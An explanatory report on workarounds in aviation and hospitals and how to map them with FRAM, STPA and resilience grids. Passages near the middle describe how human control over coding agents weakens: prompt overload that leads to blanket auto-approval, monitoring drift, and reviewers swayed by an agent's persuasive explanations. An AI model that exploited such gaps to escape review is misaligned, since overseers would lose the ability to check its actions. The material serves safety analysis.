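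A LOSA observer sits in the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, during a scheduled flight. Most observers are active pilots from the same airline, but the FAA recommends assigning them to aircraft types they don't fly, so that they look at the big picture rather than fine detail. Typically 10% to 20% come from outside the airline and can notice problems its own staff have stopped seeing. Observers interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger.

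The observer writes an account of the flight and codes three kinds of event:

- **Threats** come from outside the crew and make the flight harder, such as a thunderstorm or a mistake by air traffic control.
- **Errors** are things the crew does or fails to do that depart from what they or the airline intended, such as a missed callout.
- **Undesired aircraft states** are situations in which the crew's actions have clearly reduced the safety margin, such as an unstable approach to the runway.

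For each threat or error, the observer also records how the crew handled it. When a crew catches its own mistake ten seconds later, the record helps the airline understand how its pilots recover. Afterwards, people who know the aircraft type check the coded errors against the manuals. If an observer has recorded a missed callout that no written procedure requires, the reviewers delete that error.

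An airline's other safety data usually cover unwanted events. Flight recorders flag an aircraft that has exceeded a set limit, and pilots file reports about adverse events. A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) covers the whole flight, whatever the outcome, so it is suitable for finding workarounds. The FAA notes that pilots' shortcuts rarely appear in a line check, a formal assessment in which pilots usually fly by the book. A LOSA can identify good shortcuts for the airline to share with all its pilots. It can also reveal shortcuts that rest on a mistaken assumption about safety, which the FAA calls "false expertise".

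How common a deviation is can also suggest its cause. If 5% of crews make a particular callout error, the FAA suggests the problem may be with those crews. If 50% make it, the procedure is more likely to be the problem, perhaps because the callout comes when the pilots have something more important to do.

This method depends on pilots behaving normally in front of the observer. The FAA advises airlines not to begin an audit unless the pilots' association or other pilot representatives endorse it. Management and the pilots' representatives then sign a letter promising confidentiality and no discipline. Any crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and the observer records no names, flight numbers or dates. The FAA warns that using an observation to punish a pilot, even once, might irreparably damage the programme's credibility.

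### Recording what crews do well

In 2008, the FAA set a goal of halving the rate of commercial aviation deaths by 2025. *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the industry has met this goal, and argues that further improvement requires new approaches alongside the existing ones. Flight Safety Foundation proposes one such approach in *Learning From All Operations*, whose 2021 white paper called on airlines to collect data on routine operations as well as hazardous events. The Foundation has since published a framework for describing the pressures that crews face and how they adapt.

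American Airlines had already begun something similar in 2018. Its Learning and Improvement Team consists of line pilots who ride in the cockpit, as LOSA observers do, but record what the crew does well. American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes the first 100 observed flights. Observers sorted helpful actions into four categories: learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. Each category contained more specific codes, 27 in all, such as sharing knowledge, changing the level of automation, or asking the other pilot for input. Observers also coded the phase of flight, which pilot acted first, and any outside pressure that prompted the action.

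The final dataset contained 2,052 actions. About half were coordination and only 7% were learning, which the team attributes partly to pilots coordinating by talking but being able to learn silently. Observers recorded no outside pressure for 58% of the actions. For example, a pilot may discuss a difficult arrival an hour ahead, before anything has gone wrong. An observer who took notes only when a threat appeared would miss many of these actions.

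Good performance was hard to code consistently. When four observers coded the same two written reports, they all agreed on the category for 48% of the actions and on the specific code for 27%. Two of the four were new, and the two experienced observers agreed with each other almost every time. The team then wrote a codebook, and reviewers later corrected only about 15% of the codes assigned by newly trained observers. The total number of entries also depended on how the team divided the accounts. Splitting long passages into separate actions added about 500 entries, and the team removed 110 others that showed only compliance with expected procedures.

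The first observers came from the airline's LOSA programme, and they needed about six months to break the habit of looking for errors and start noticing what went well. One LOSA observer who helped check the data concluded that nobody could do both kinds of observation on the same flight. The airline has since recruited new observers from outside LOSA.

On any flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The most surprising finding was that observers recorded the largest number of helpful actions when the captain was flying, and the smallest number when the first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. However, when the team surveyed 102 pilots, 38% thought the crew performed better when they themselves were monitoring, compared with 14% who preferred to be flying. Captains favoured monitoring especially strongly, and many pilots said it gave them a better view of the whole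 situation.

It isn't clear that the observations should settle this disagreement. They count visible actions, and an attentive captain who watches quietly because the flight is going well would add very few to the count. The count may therefore reflect who talks and takes the initiative more than how safe the flight is. The team treated the result as a finding about cockpit culture and was still investigating part of it.

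The team also holds "Shop Talks", interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with randomly selected pilots. It records nothing about each pilot except aircraft type and rank (captain or first officer). In early 2021 it asked about returning to work after long absences during the pandemic. One captain had made callouts from an aircraft type he used to fly, until the first officer asked what he was doing. A first officer said he liked to offer to fly the first leg when a captain had been away for a while, so that the captain could "get the big picture back". The airline published these examples for its other pilots. In 2021, the team was still asking what safety improvements the airline had made because of its data.

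### How do people behave when someone is watching?

The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will give an "angel" performance. For the same reason, it advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident or incident before running a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Koppel and colleagues likewise assumed that nurses would follow the rules more closely under observation, so their study would, if anything, undercount workarounds. Crews' right to refuse an observer could also lead to an undercount if those who take the most shortcuts are the most likely to refuse.

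Researchers who studied workarounds and medication errors in Dutch hospitals used disguised observation to reduce this problem. The observer accompanied the nurse openly, but the nurse didn't know the observer was recording errors and workarounds. This gives nurses less reason to hide a particular practice, although they may still take more care with a stranger beside them. But people take part without knowing what the study is about, and an employer caught doing this could lose the trust that an airline tries to build with its letters and promises.

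Interviews have the same problem, because people can also present themselves well in conversation. *I know I shouldn't but …* compared nurses' work at two Australian hospitals with a map of each hospital's official medication process, based on policy documents, training sessions and expert advice. The researchers followed nurses through their shifts and asked about any departure from the map to determine whether it was a workaround. During 91 full or partial shifts, they routinely saw workarounds that some nurses denied using or tolerating. Some of those nurses may have been protecting themselves, but others may not have thought of a familiar fix as a workaround.

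What researchers learn can also depend on whom they ask. In *Dark knights*, Steen, Norman and colleagues (2024) held separate group discussions with nine pilots at a European airline, three members of its safety department and six people from the national aviation authority. The airline leases out its aircraft with crews, so its pilots often have to adapt to unfamiliar airports and other airlines' procedures. The pilots talked about time pressure, last-minute changes and procedures they had made up themselves. The safety department was more concerned about well-meaning pilots who cut corners, and did not discuss time pressure. The authority's staff focused on whether pilots felt able to say that they were too tired to fly. These are small groups from one airline and one regulator, but a researcher who spoke only to the safety department would have learned about the shortcuts and not about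 time pressure, a major reason for them.

### What do the methods cost?

Observation takes a lot of staff time. The FAA estimates that an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least 10 observers. At its maximum of two flights per observer per day, the audit takes 75 observer-days, plus 20 to 30 for training. The whole project takes 6 to 12 months, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years. American Airlines planned for nine pilots to spend a combined 36 days a month on its Learning and Improvement Team, with help from an analyst. It expected the team to observe 100 flights, conduct 50 interviews and collect 200 survey responses in 2021, and to analyze the airline's other safety data.

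Interviews take less time per person. The 118 interviews about security took about 98 hours in total, and paying participants $40 each cost about $4,700. These figures exclude transcription and coding. Once a system records overrides automatically, collecting another month of logs takes very little work, although somebody still has to interpret them.

Observation is expensive, so samples are small and miss rare practices. The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights for each aircraft type. If crews use a certain shortcut on one flight in 20, and behave the same with an observer on board, the chance that it never appears in 50 flights is 0.95^50, or about 8%. For a shortcut used on one flight in 100, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 60%. More observers would help, but choosing the flights well is cheaper. The FAA suggests that airlines send more observers to an airport if pilots' reports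 point to a problem with departures there. The hospital researchers did much the same when they used a month of override logs to decide what to watch next. But this approach leads observers towards problems that have already left some trace. To find something like the cart in the hallway, they also need to spend time on ordinary shifts that nobody has flagged.

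## How can the gap between intended and actual work be mapped?

Observations and interviews can produce a list of workarounds without showing how one part of the work affects another. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel developed, maps those connections. An analyst usually draws one map from the written procedure and another from what people do, then compares them.

The word "resonance" is an analogy with physics. Small pushes can make a swing go very high if they come at the right moments. Similarly, small variations in several parts of the work can coincide and have a large effect, even if none of them would matter alone. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) calls the method more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express this kind of variation in numbers.

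In an invented example, a programmer at an online shop notices that discount codes sometimes apply twice and asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent must ask for her approval before it runs a command on her computer.

### Mapping the intended work

The analyst begins by listing the functions, which are the things that people, organisations or machines have to do for the work to succeed. Hollnagel suggests starting with about four to six and listing them all before describing any of them in detail. The bug fix starts with four:

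- To describe the bug (programmer)
- To propose a command (agent)
- To review the command (programmer)
- To run the command (agent)

The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. For "to review the command", they might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | In the example | Connected function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A permission prompt showing the command | To propose a command |
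| Output | The result | Approval or refusal | To run the command |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The programmer understands the bug | To describe the bug |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The programmer's attention | To assign the work |
| Control | What regulates it | A rule that a person approves each command, unless a programmer has marked it as routine | To set the approval rules |
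| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The fix is due tomorrow evening | To assign the work |

The analyst had to add two of the connected functions, "to assign the work" and "to set the approval rules", to the original list because every aspect must connect to another function. In Hollnagel's instant noodle example, the cook has to wait two to three minutes, but nothing in the first version of the map provides that time, so the analyst adds "to read the instructions". In the bug fix, the added functions belong to the manager and the team that sets the rules. A guide to answering permission prompts would probably mention neither function, although both affect how carefully the programmer can read.

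A map could keep growing like this forever, so the analyst treats some functions as background, assuming they stay the same while the work lasts. In the intended version, the deadline and the approval rules are background. The agent asks for approval ten times, one command at a time. Each prompt takes about 30 seconds to read, so the programmer spends five minutes reading them all and has more than a day to do so.

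### Mapping the actual work

Next, the analyst records how each function's output varies. On Hollnagel's simpler scale, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on what the next function needs, so a one-line description of the bug may be precise enough for the colleague who wrote the code but imprecise for the agent.

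Hollnagel assumes by default that machines vary little, people vary quickly and widely, and organisations vary slowly but widely. When Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM to coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they had to drop the assumption about machines, because the same request might lead an agent to run 10 commands one day and 60 another.

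In the actual version, the agent splits the job among four copies of itself, which search different parts of the code. Together they need 60 approvals, and whenever the programmer finishes reading one prompt, others are waiting. At 11:20, just as they start, her manager moves the deadline to noon because a sale is about to begin. Reading all 60 prompts would take 30 of her 40 minutes.

She reads a dozen, and nearly all are for commands that start with "python" and run a test, so she marks every command that starts with "python" as routine. But Python is a programming language, so the new rule covers almost anything the agent could write a program to do, including deleting customers' orders.

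| Output | Intended version | Actual version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts | On time: 10, one at a time | Too early: 60, with several waiting at once |
| Deadline | On time: known from the start, with a day to spare | Too late: changed with 40 minutes left |
| Approval rule | Precise: exempts only commands known to be routine | Imprecise: exempts everything that starts with "python" |
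| The programmer's review | On time and precise | Not at all, for most commands |

The analyst can now trace how the variations combine. With the original deadline, the extra prompts would have taken the programmer 25 minutes out of a long day. If only the deadline had changed, she could still have read ten prompts in five minutes. The extra prompts and the changed deadline together gave her a reason to create the broad rule, which removed the check. The approval rules were also no longer background, since she changed them in the middle of the task.

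Nothing has broken. The agent asked when it was supposed to, the manager was entitled to move the deadline, and the team allowed programmers to mark commands as routine. But a command that deletes orders would now run as easily as one that runs a test. A colleague who reviews the code before the shop publishes it might catch a bad fix, but could not stop a command that had already run. If nothing goes wrong that day, there will be no incident to report, and the log will contain only commands that the rules allowed.

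FRAM is more useful before an incident than after it, when an investigator could explain the same events as a simple chain of causes. Beforehand, an analyst can use it to see that the review depends on a deadline and a rule, and ask what would happen if both changed on the same day.

*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of a veterinary hospital, describes earlier FRAM research by Schutijser and colleagues on medication double-checks by hospital staff. Time pressure, interruptions and mismatched resources contributed to staff skipping the checks or doing them superficially.

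### Deciding what to watch or change

The last step is to propose ways to monitor and manage the variation. Hollnagel (2017) lists indicators, barriers and design changes as examples. The shop could track what share of commands run without anyone reading them, or compare the time needed to read the prompts with the time available. It could limit exemptions to exact commands. It could also run the agent on a computer that has no access to customers' orders, so that fewer commands would need approval.

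The map does not rank these options or show how well any of them would work. Hollnagel's guide focuses on listing the functions and describing their variation, and omits the final step as beyond the basics. Verhagen and colleagues criticise FRAM for this, noting that Hollnagel's book on the method contains advice to "dampen" variation that is getting out of hand, but that it remains unclear how to do so except by constraining people's behaviour in the traditional way. If the shop responded to its map by banning exemptions, the programmer would be back to 60 prompts and 40 minutes.

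Some hospitals have used such maps to change how they work. *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done* describes a FRAM study of physical restraint on a hospital ward, which found a gap between the concerns in the protocol and the methods staff used. The researchers and the ward's nurses then designed a new way of working, using the map as a basis for discussion rather than a source of solutions. A working group on restraint later made the new approach part of the ward's quality efforts.

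### Using FRAM to design a clinical tool

Researchers have also used FRAM to decide what a computer system should do. Damoiseaux-Volman, Medlock and colleagues (2021), in *Falls and delirium in older inpatients*, wanted to design software that would help clinicians follow guidelines on preventing falls and on delirium, a sudden confusion common among older hospital patients. They used national guidelines to describe the intended work, and 24 individual and small-group interviews with 18 clinicians to describe the actual work.

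The two versions differed substantially for both conditions. The researchers linked clinicians' preferences to particular functions on the maps to identify several places where software could help. It could remind staff to screen patients, group the orders needed for a risk assessment, suggest preventive measures for a particular patient, and support medication reviews. The study produced an initial design, so it doesn't show whether the software would reduce falls or delirium. It also relied on interviews alone, so it may have missed workarounds the clinicians didn't mention.

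*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* takes a similar approach with direct observation. Its FRAM model covers 28 observations of wound care after surgery and is meant to help engineers design robotic assistants for the work as staff actually do it. Guidance from the University of York, *Defining the operating environment*, recommends FRAM for clinical AI more generally, and gives the example of a pump that sets insulin doses by itself for patients in intensive care. The pump's designers need to consider how it communicates with nurses, doctors and the electronic patient record, as well as test whether it controls blood sugar.

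### How much depends on the analyst?

When people describe the same work differently, the analyst has to choose what goes on the map. In *From FRAM Guidelines to Reality*, Luijcks, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. In one of their studies, they mapped how a Dutch hospital ward diagnosed and treated delirium. They interviewed three nurses, two physicians and a manager, and observed 12 shifts.

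The final map had 33 functions, 10 of which were each mentioned by only one interviewee. Seven of those 10 were missing from the hospital's protocol. If the researchers had included only functions that at least two people mentioned, they would have missed these differences, and the ward would have seemed to follow its protocol more closely. That rule would be a poor choice for finding workarounds, since a workaround may well be something only one person is willing to describe.

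The interviewees also contradicted each other. Management said patients always received an information folder, while nurses said the folders were never there during their shifts. Luijcks and colleagues put the folder on the map with an asterisk. They recommend colouring each function by how many people mentioned it, so that readers can see the disagreement and judge the analyst's choices.

Even with good interviews, drawing the maps takes a lot of work. A second study examined how two hospitals managed blood-thinning drugs around surgery. The researchers identified 12 steps in the official process but asked about only four, to get enough detail while keeping interviews to an hour or less. Patriarca warns that analysing every connection by hand may not work for large systems, and describes attempts to combine FRAM with computer simulation. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) add in *Operationalising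 FRAM in Healthcare* that gaps in the guidance on using FRAM could lead to misuse and disappointing results.

### Mapping coding agents at an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to a much larger version of the bug fix. They imagined a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own agents to write code. Their map has six functions, including monitoring the agents, adding finished code to the company's codebase and setting the policies that govern everything else.

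They found four ways in which ordinary variation could weaken the company's controls:

- **Drift:** over months, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the same number of reviewers handle more and more code. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce control.
- **A new model:** an upgrade changes how the agent behaves overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old model.
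- **Agent-written standards:** as agents write more of the tests and documentation, their biases become part of what the company uses to judge their later work.
- **Persuasive explanations:** reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may confirm what it says it did rather than check the code independently. This could happen even to a reviewer with plenty of time.

These are hypotheses about what could happen. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they mapped work-as-imagined, and they say confirming the patterns would require a company's operational data. A language model also helped them find connections and suggest candidate patterns. They rejected some early ideas, including one that proved unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. FRAM also treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions,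 so it isn't designed for an AI agent that deliberately tries to evade its monitors.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *From Silos to Systems* (2024) credits to Leveson and Thomas, starts from unsafe control actions instead. The analyst lists the losses an organisation wants to avoid, maps who controls what, and asks when each control action, or its absence, would be dangerous. In the bug fix, one unsafe control action is approving a command that deletes customers' orders. The analyst would then ask why the programmer might approve it, and the flood of prompts could be one reason. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their imagined company, and one unsafe action they found was stopping an agent too late because the decision took too long or the warning was delayed. They suggest using STPA first to find hazards in the design, then FRAM to explore how everyday work could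 produce them. STPA is probably the easier place to start for a company that already knows which outcomes it fears, while FRAM is more helpful when managers don't know how people get the work done.

### Scoring the four abilities

FRAM maps one activity in detail. The Resilience Assessment Grid, which Patriarca calls the Resilience Analysis Grid, gives a broader view of an organisation, based on staff ratings of its abilities to monitor, respond, anticipate and learn. The organisation first decides which part of its work to assess, then adapts standard questions with help from people who know that work. Staff answer on a scale, and the results go on a star-shaped chart with one axis for each item.

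Patriarca gives an example from a hospital department that provides anaesthesia for brain surgery. Doctors answered questions about anticipation on a five-point scale: none, not much, enough, more than enough, completely. Residents, who are still in training, rated their involvement in research higher than staff doctors did. Patriarca suggests they may therefore be better able to anticipate problems, because research keeps their knowledge up to date. That inference is a stretch, and it shows why the questions need to be closely related to the ability being assessed.

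A company that uses coding agents could adapt the grid with questions like these, which are also invented:

| Ability | Sample questions |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor | How much do you know about which commands ran without anyone reading them? How much warning would you get if the agents began asking for approval far more often? |
| Respond | How much time do programmers have to question a command when a deadline is close? How much practice have you had in stopping an agent partway through a task? |
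| Anticipate | How much do you check the approval rules before switching to a new model? How much reviewing time do you plan for before giving agents more work? |
| Learn | How much do teams discuss shortcuts that worked, as well as ones that caused trouble? How much do programmers' complaints about prompts influence the approval rules? |

A survey like this takes much less work than a FRAM study, but the chart only records how people rated the organisation at one moment. Patriarca cautions that it doesn't measure resilience itself. Differences between groups may be more informative than the scores. If programmers answer "not much" to the question about deadlines and their managers answer "more than enough", the company has found a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and averaging the answers to "enough" would hide it.

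## When is a workaround dangerous?

A hospital that finds a workaround still has to decide whether to stop it. The best numbers on how dangerous workarounds are come from *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, a 2018 study of barcode scanning in four Dutch hospitals.

Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses as they gave medicines to 1,230 patients. The researchers compared the students' notes with each ward's procedures to identify workarounds, and with the doctors' prescriptions to identify errors. Of 5,793 administrations, 3,633 involved at least one workaround (62.7%, though the 2018 abstract gives 66%). In 1,307 of those, the nurse departed from the basic procedure, for example by scanning nothing. In another 1,017, the nurse worked around scanning the patient, for example because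 the patient had no wristband on.

The odds of a medication error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround, with a 95% interval of 2.49 to 3.78.

### Three times the odds

The figure of 3.06 is a ratio of odds, which differs from a ratio of risks. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 doses in 100 contain an error, the risk is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives 0.765, which corresponds to a risk of 0.765/1.765, or 43%. In this example, an error becomes slightly more than twice as likely, not three times as likely.

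When errors are rare, the two measures are nearly equal. From a starting risk of 2%, the same odds ratio gives a risk of 5.9%, which is 2.9 times as high. Either starting point is realistic, because the researchers had found error rates between 2% and 20% in a pilot study of four other hospitals.

The study can't show that the workarounds caused the errors. Nurses chose when to use a workaround, and they may have done so mostly in conditions that produce errors anyway. A nurse with too many patients might skip a scan and, separately, forget a tablet. Researchers can adjust for such conditions if they measure them. In the study's protocol, the researchers planned to adjust for the hospital, the type of ward, the day, the time of the round, the class of drug, how the patient took it and the number of drugs per patient, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

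The kinds of error also make it less likely that the workarounds simply caused the errors. Omissions, in which a patient didn't get a prescribed drug, made up 78% of the errors. Only 8% involved a drug that nobody had ordered, and 6% a wrong dose. Scanning is best at catching a wrong drug or a wrong patient, so it isn't obvious why skipping it would lead to so many omissions. Perhaps nurses who didn't scan also didn't look at the list of drugs that were due. But if a drug was missing from the patient's tray, the nurse couldn't have scanned it or given it, and the workaround would not have caused the omission.

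Part of the association may come from the definitions. The protocol's examples of workarounds include a nurse who, after a disturbance, forgets a patient or gives a drug twice. Both are also errors, and neither is a workaround as Alter or Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk define the term, because their definitions require intent.

Errors don't always cause harm, either. British research cited by van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, found that between 0.6% and 21% of the administration errors that reach patients harm them. The Dutch student observers had instructions to step in if they noticed a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. But by the rule of three, seeing no dangerous errors in 3,633 administrations with workarounds is compatible with a rate of about one in 1,200, even if the students would have recognised every one.

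This means that a hospital shouldn't expect to eliminate two thirds of the errors on these rounds by forbidding workarounds. The scans can still help, though. The protocol cites earlier studies in which error rates fell from 14.4% to 9.9% after hospitals introduced barcode systems.

### Busy wards and blame

The same observations show when nurses were most likely to use workarounds. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. The odds ratios are theirs, adjusted for the other factors they measured.

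| Condition | Administrations with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five or fewer patients per nurse | 44.6% | Comparison group |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 84.6% | 5.61 |
| Morning round, 6 to 10 a.m. | 54.0% | Comparison group |
| Evening round, 6 to 10 p.m. | 93.8% | 3.60 |
| Nurse with less than two years' experience | 60.4% | Comparison group |
| Nurse with at least two years' experience | 63.3% | 1.03 |

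With six or more patients per nurse, workarounds were about 1.9 times as common, and the odds of one were 5.61 times as high. The two ratios differ so much because workarounds were frequent.

Workload is a plausible explanation, but some of its apparent effect could be due to differences in software. Nurses had an average of four or five patients at two of the hospitals and six or seven at the other two, and each hospital used different barcode software. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses but didn't include the hospital as a separate factor.

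Either explanation weakens the case for blaming individual nurses. On the evening round, more than nine in ten administrations involved a workaround, so disciplining a nurse whose skipped scan came before an error would punish her for something nearly all her colleagues did. More experience made no clear difference, although the researchers only compared nurses with less than two years' experience to those with more. Van der Veen and colleagues recommend looking at staffing and schedules, and suggest that pharmacy technicians could take over some medication rounds. They add that this could be costly, that technicians would know less about the patients, and that the idea would need to be tested in a trial. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, similarly describes wristbands and drug packages without working barcodes,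 inflexible software and distractions on the ward.

Punishment may not produce compliance. *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals’ adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* describes a study in which monitoring and threats of sanctions had no effect on whether physicians followed the rules. Punishment can also give staff a reason to hide what they do. At one of the two Australian hospitals in *I know I shouldn't but …*, the medication system displayed an alert beside the name of every patient whose drugs were overdue, and colleagues could easily see which nurse was responsible. Nurses said the alerts made them feel they had failed. Some marked late drugs as "delayed", which removed the alert but didn't get the drug to the patient any sooner.

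A nurse can still be careless. If she has three patients, a working scanner and a legible wristband, and skips the scan because she can't be bothered, workload is no excuse. But a manager can't tell from a skipped scan alone whether the nurse was careless.

### Workarounds that protect patients

Many nurses say they break rules for the patient's sake. In the Australian study, some left the computer outside the room of a patient with a drug-resistant infection, because wheeling it in and out could spread the infection. They knew this made a medication error more likely, so they labelled the medicine cups with the patient's details, or had a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud. Others printed the record, used it in the room and threw it away there.

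Another nurse said that nurses didn't always follow the policy of going to the bedside in pairs for intravenous drugs. She said that following it every time would take so long that patients would die waiting for their medicines. A second nurse always went for the more complex or dangerous drugs.

Following the procedure perfectly can also let an error through. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, every barcode will match and the system will approve the drug. Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the main barrier to this error is a nurse who knows the patient well enough to question the order. Sometimes staff don't have the right equipment. AHRQ PSNet's *Primary workaround secondary complication* describes a case in which staff had no replacement for a patient's feeding tube, so they put a urinary catheter into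 the opening in the patient's abdomen to stop it from closing.

These cases show why a workaround might protect someone, but not whether it did. When Debono and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013, they found no study that had measured a benefit to patient safety. They did find one in which nurses who didn't check a patient's identity were more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. The Australian study recorded what nurses did and how they felt about it, but not what happened to the patients.

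Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, came closer to measuring both sides. They surveyed more than 4,000 nurses in US hospitals about how often their units used workarounds and how often they had problems with supplies, equipment or services. They matched the answers to audits of bedsores (pressure injuries) among more than 21,000 patients on 262 units. Bedsores are a reasonable measure of nursing care because nurses can often prevent them by turning patients every couple of hours, which takes time and at least two people.

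Overall, units with more workarounds didn't have significantly more bedsores, but the result depended on how often supplies failed. On units where supply failures were rare, an increase of one standard deviation in workarounds went with a roughly 50% higher risk of bedsores for each patient. On units where failures were common, more workarounds went with slightly fewer bedsores, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

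Tucker and colleagues attribute this to two different reasons for working around a process. When a unit lacks supplies, taking them from another unit gets the patient treated. When it has what it needs, a workaround is more likely to be a shortcut, such as labelling a routine laboratory test as urgent. The survey fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because it measured averages for whole units and didn't link individual workarounds to individual patients. A badly run unit might have both more shortcuts and more bedsores without one causing the other. The study is good evidence against treating all workarounds alike, but much weaker evidence that any of them protect patients.

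### How a safe adaptation becomes unsafe

A workaround can be safe when somebody invents it and dangerous a year later. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle disaster, describes one way this happens. In what she called the normalization of deviance, an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because it hasn't yet caused harm.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found damage to a ring. They studied it and decided that it was within a tolerable margin, and the shuttle flew again. The engineers found more damage after later flights and kept widening what they considered acceptable, partly because each joint had a second ring behind the first. Before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that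 built the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. They couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them. A joint failed, and all seven astronauts died. Cold makes rubber stiffer, so the low temperature had affected the backup ring as well.

In Vaughan's account, most of these people weren't breaking rules, because the damage had been accepted in formal reviews before each flight. Unlike a nurse's private shortcut, this deviation was written down and approved. In one way that is more worrying, since it still became normal.

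Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more gradual process in 1997. Managers want work to cost less, and the people doing it want it to take less effort. Both pressures push everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation, beyond which accidents happen. Nobody can see exactly where this boundary is. In a system with several safeguards, losing one usually has no visible effect.

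The boundary also moves when other people change what they do. Suppose a nurse stops scanning wristbands because the pharmacy sends each patient's drugs in a labelled tray. A pharmacy technician, expecting the nurse to scan everything, fills the trays faster and checks them less. Either shortcut might be fairly safe alone, but together they mean that nobody checks carefully. Rasmussen thought that organisations should make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, rather than try to eliminate every deviation.

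A problem is hard to notice when people work around it successfully and nobody complains. In 2003, Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson reported that hospital nurses tended to fix the immediate problem and return to their patients without doing anything to prevent it from happening again. Debono and colleagues, who summarise this work, note that nurses often turned to colleagues they were close to instead of the people best placed to correct the cause, which protected their reputation for competence. One nurse said that "working around problems is just part of my job". Tucker and Edmondson concluded that the nurses weren't lazy or uncommitted.

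A quick fix helps the patient but hides the problem. A nurse who borrows a missing drug from another ward gets it to the patient on time, but the pharmacy doesn't learn that its delivery was short, and the next nurse has to go looking too. Supply failures and the workarounds for them can take up to 10% of a nurse's day, according to Tucker and colleagues.

Senior nurses also pass workarounds on to junior ones, and some of the original caution can get lost. The nurse who first taped a barcode to the medication cart may have known to ask each patient's name before scanning it. A new colleague who learns only to scan the barcode has picked up a more dangerous practice.

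### Questions for judging a workaround

The evidence suggests six questions to ask about a workaround. They are more useful than asking whether somebody broke a rule, though the answers don't add up to a score.

**Which safeguard does it remove?** Lichtner and Dowding break the barcode procedure into separate checks. The nurse confirms that the wristband belongs to the patient, scans it to open the right record, and scans the drug to compare it with the order. She does this for one patient at a time, before giving the drug, and pays attention to any alerts. A workaround that skips one of these checks defeats part of the system's purpose, but one that only changes how the nurse does them may not. For example, if a patient's wristband has come off, the nurse can confirm with the patient that it is theirs and then scan it.

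**Does another safeguard remain?** The remaining safeguard must work when the first one fails. The shuttle's second O-ring was a poor backup in the cold, and a tray label is a poor backup if the pharmacy is relying on the nurse's scan to catch errors.

A workaround is more dangerous when no one can reverse the harm it might cause. A late vitamin tablet does little damage, but a large overdose of insulin can kill. *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2016) reports an experiment in which nurses treated a simulated patient without knowing that some supplies were missing. The patient needed 8 units of insulin, but the syringes at hand had the wrong scale. Nurses could walk to a distant storeroom for the right syringe or convert the dose themselves. In one set of conditions, 26% converted the dose, and 22% of those gave 80 units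 by mistake. Most of the conversions were correct, but avoiding a walk does not justify the risk of a tenfold overdose.

**Who bears the risk?** A workaround often saves one person time while putting someone else at risk, and patients seldom know that a nurse has skipped a check. A workaround can also shift risk from one patient to another, as when a nurse keeps the computer out of an infectious patient's room.

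A workaround is more dangerous when it applies beyond the case that prompted it. A decision about one torn wristband affects only that patient, but a label on a cart affects every nurse who uses the cart and every patient they serve from it. Auto-approval in a coding agent similarly covers later actions that nobody has seen.

If users can see when a workaround fails, they can learn from the failure and stop using it. If they can't, a long run without apparent trouble may only mean that nobody noticed any.

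In one workaround that Koppel and colleagues found, a nurse takes the scanner into an infectious patient's room and leaves its computer in the hallway.

| Question | Scanning a copied wristband on the cart | Leaving the computer in the hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard removed | The check that the person in the bed is the patient in the record | The nurse's view of the warnings; she still scans the patient and the drug |
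| Another safeguard | Only if the nurse asks for the patient's name and date of birth, and the patient can answer | A colleague at the door who reads the screen aloud |
| Reversible harm | Depends on the drug | Depends on the drug |
| Who bears the risk | The patient, and possibly a second one who misses a dose | This patient, while others are less likely to catch the infection |
| Spread | Likely, because the label stays on the cart | Limited, if nurses do it only for infectious patients |
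| Visible failure | No, because the computer shows a match | Not from the bedside, but the warning is on the screen |

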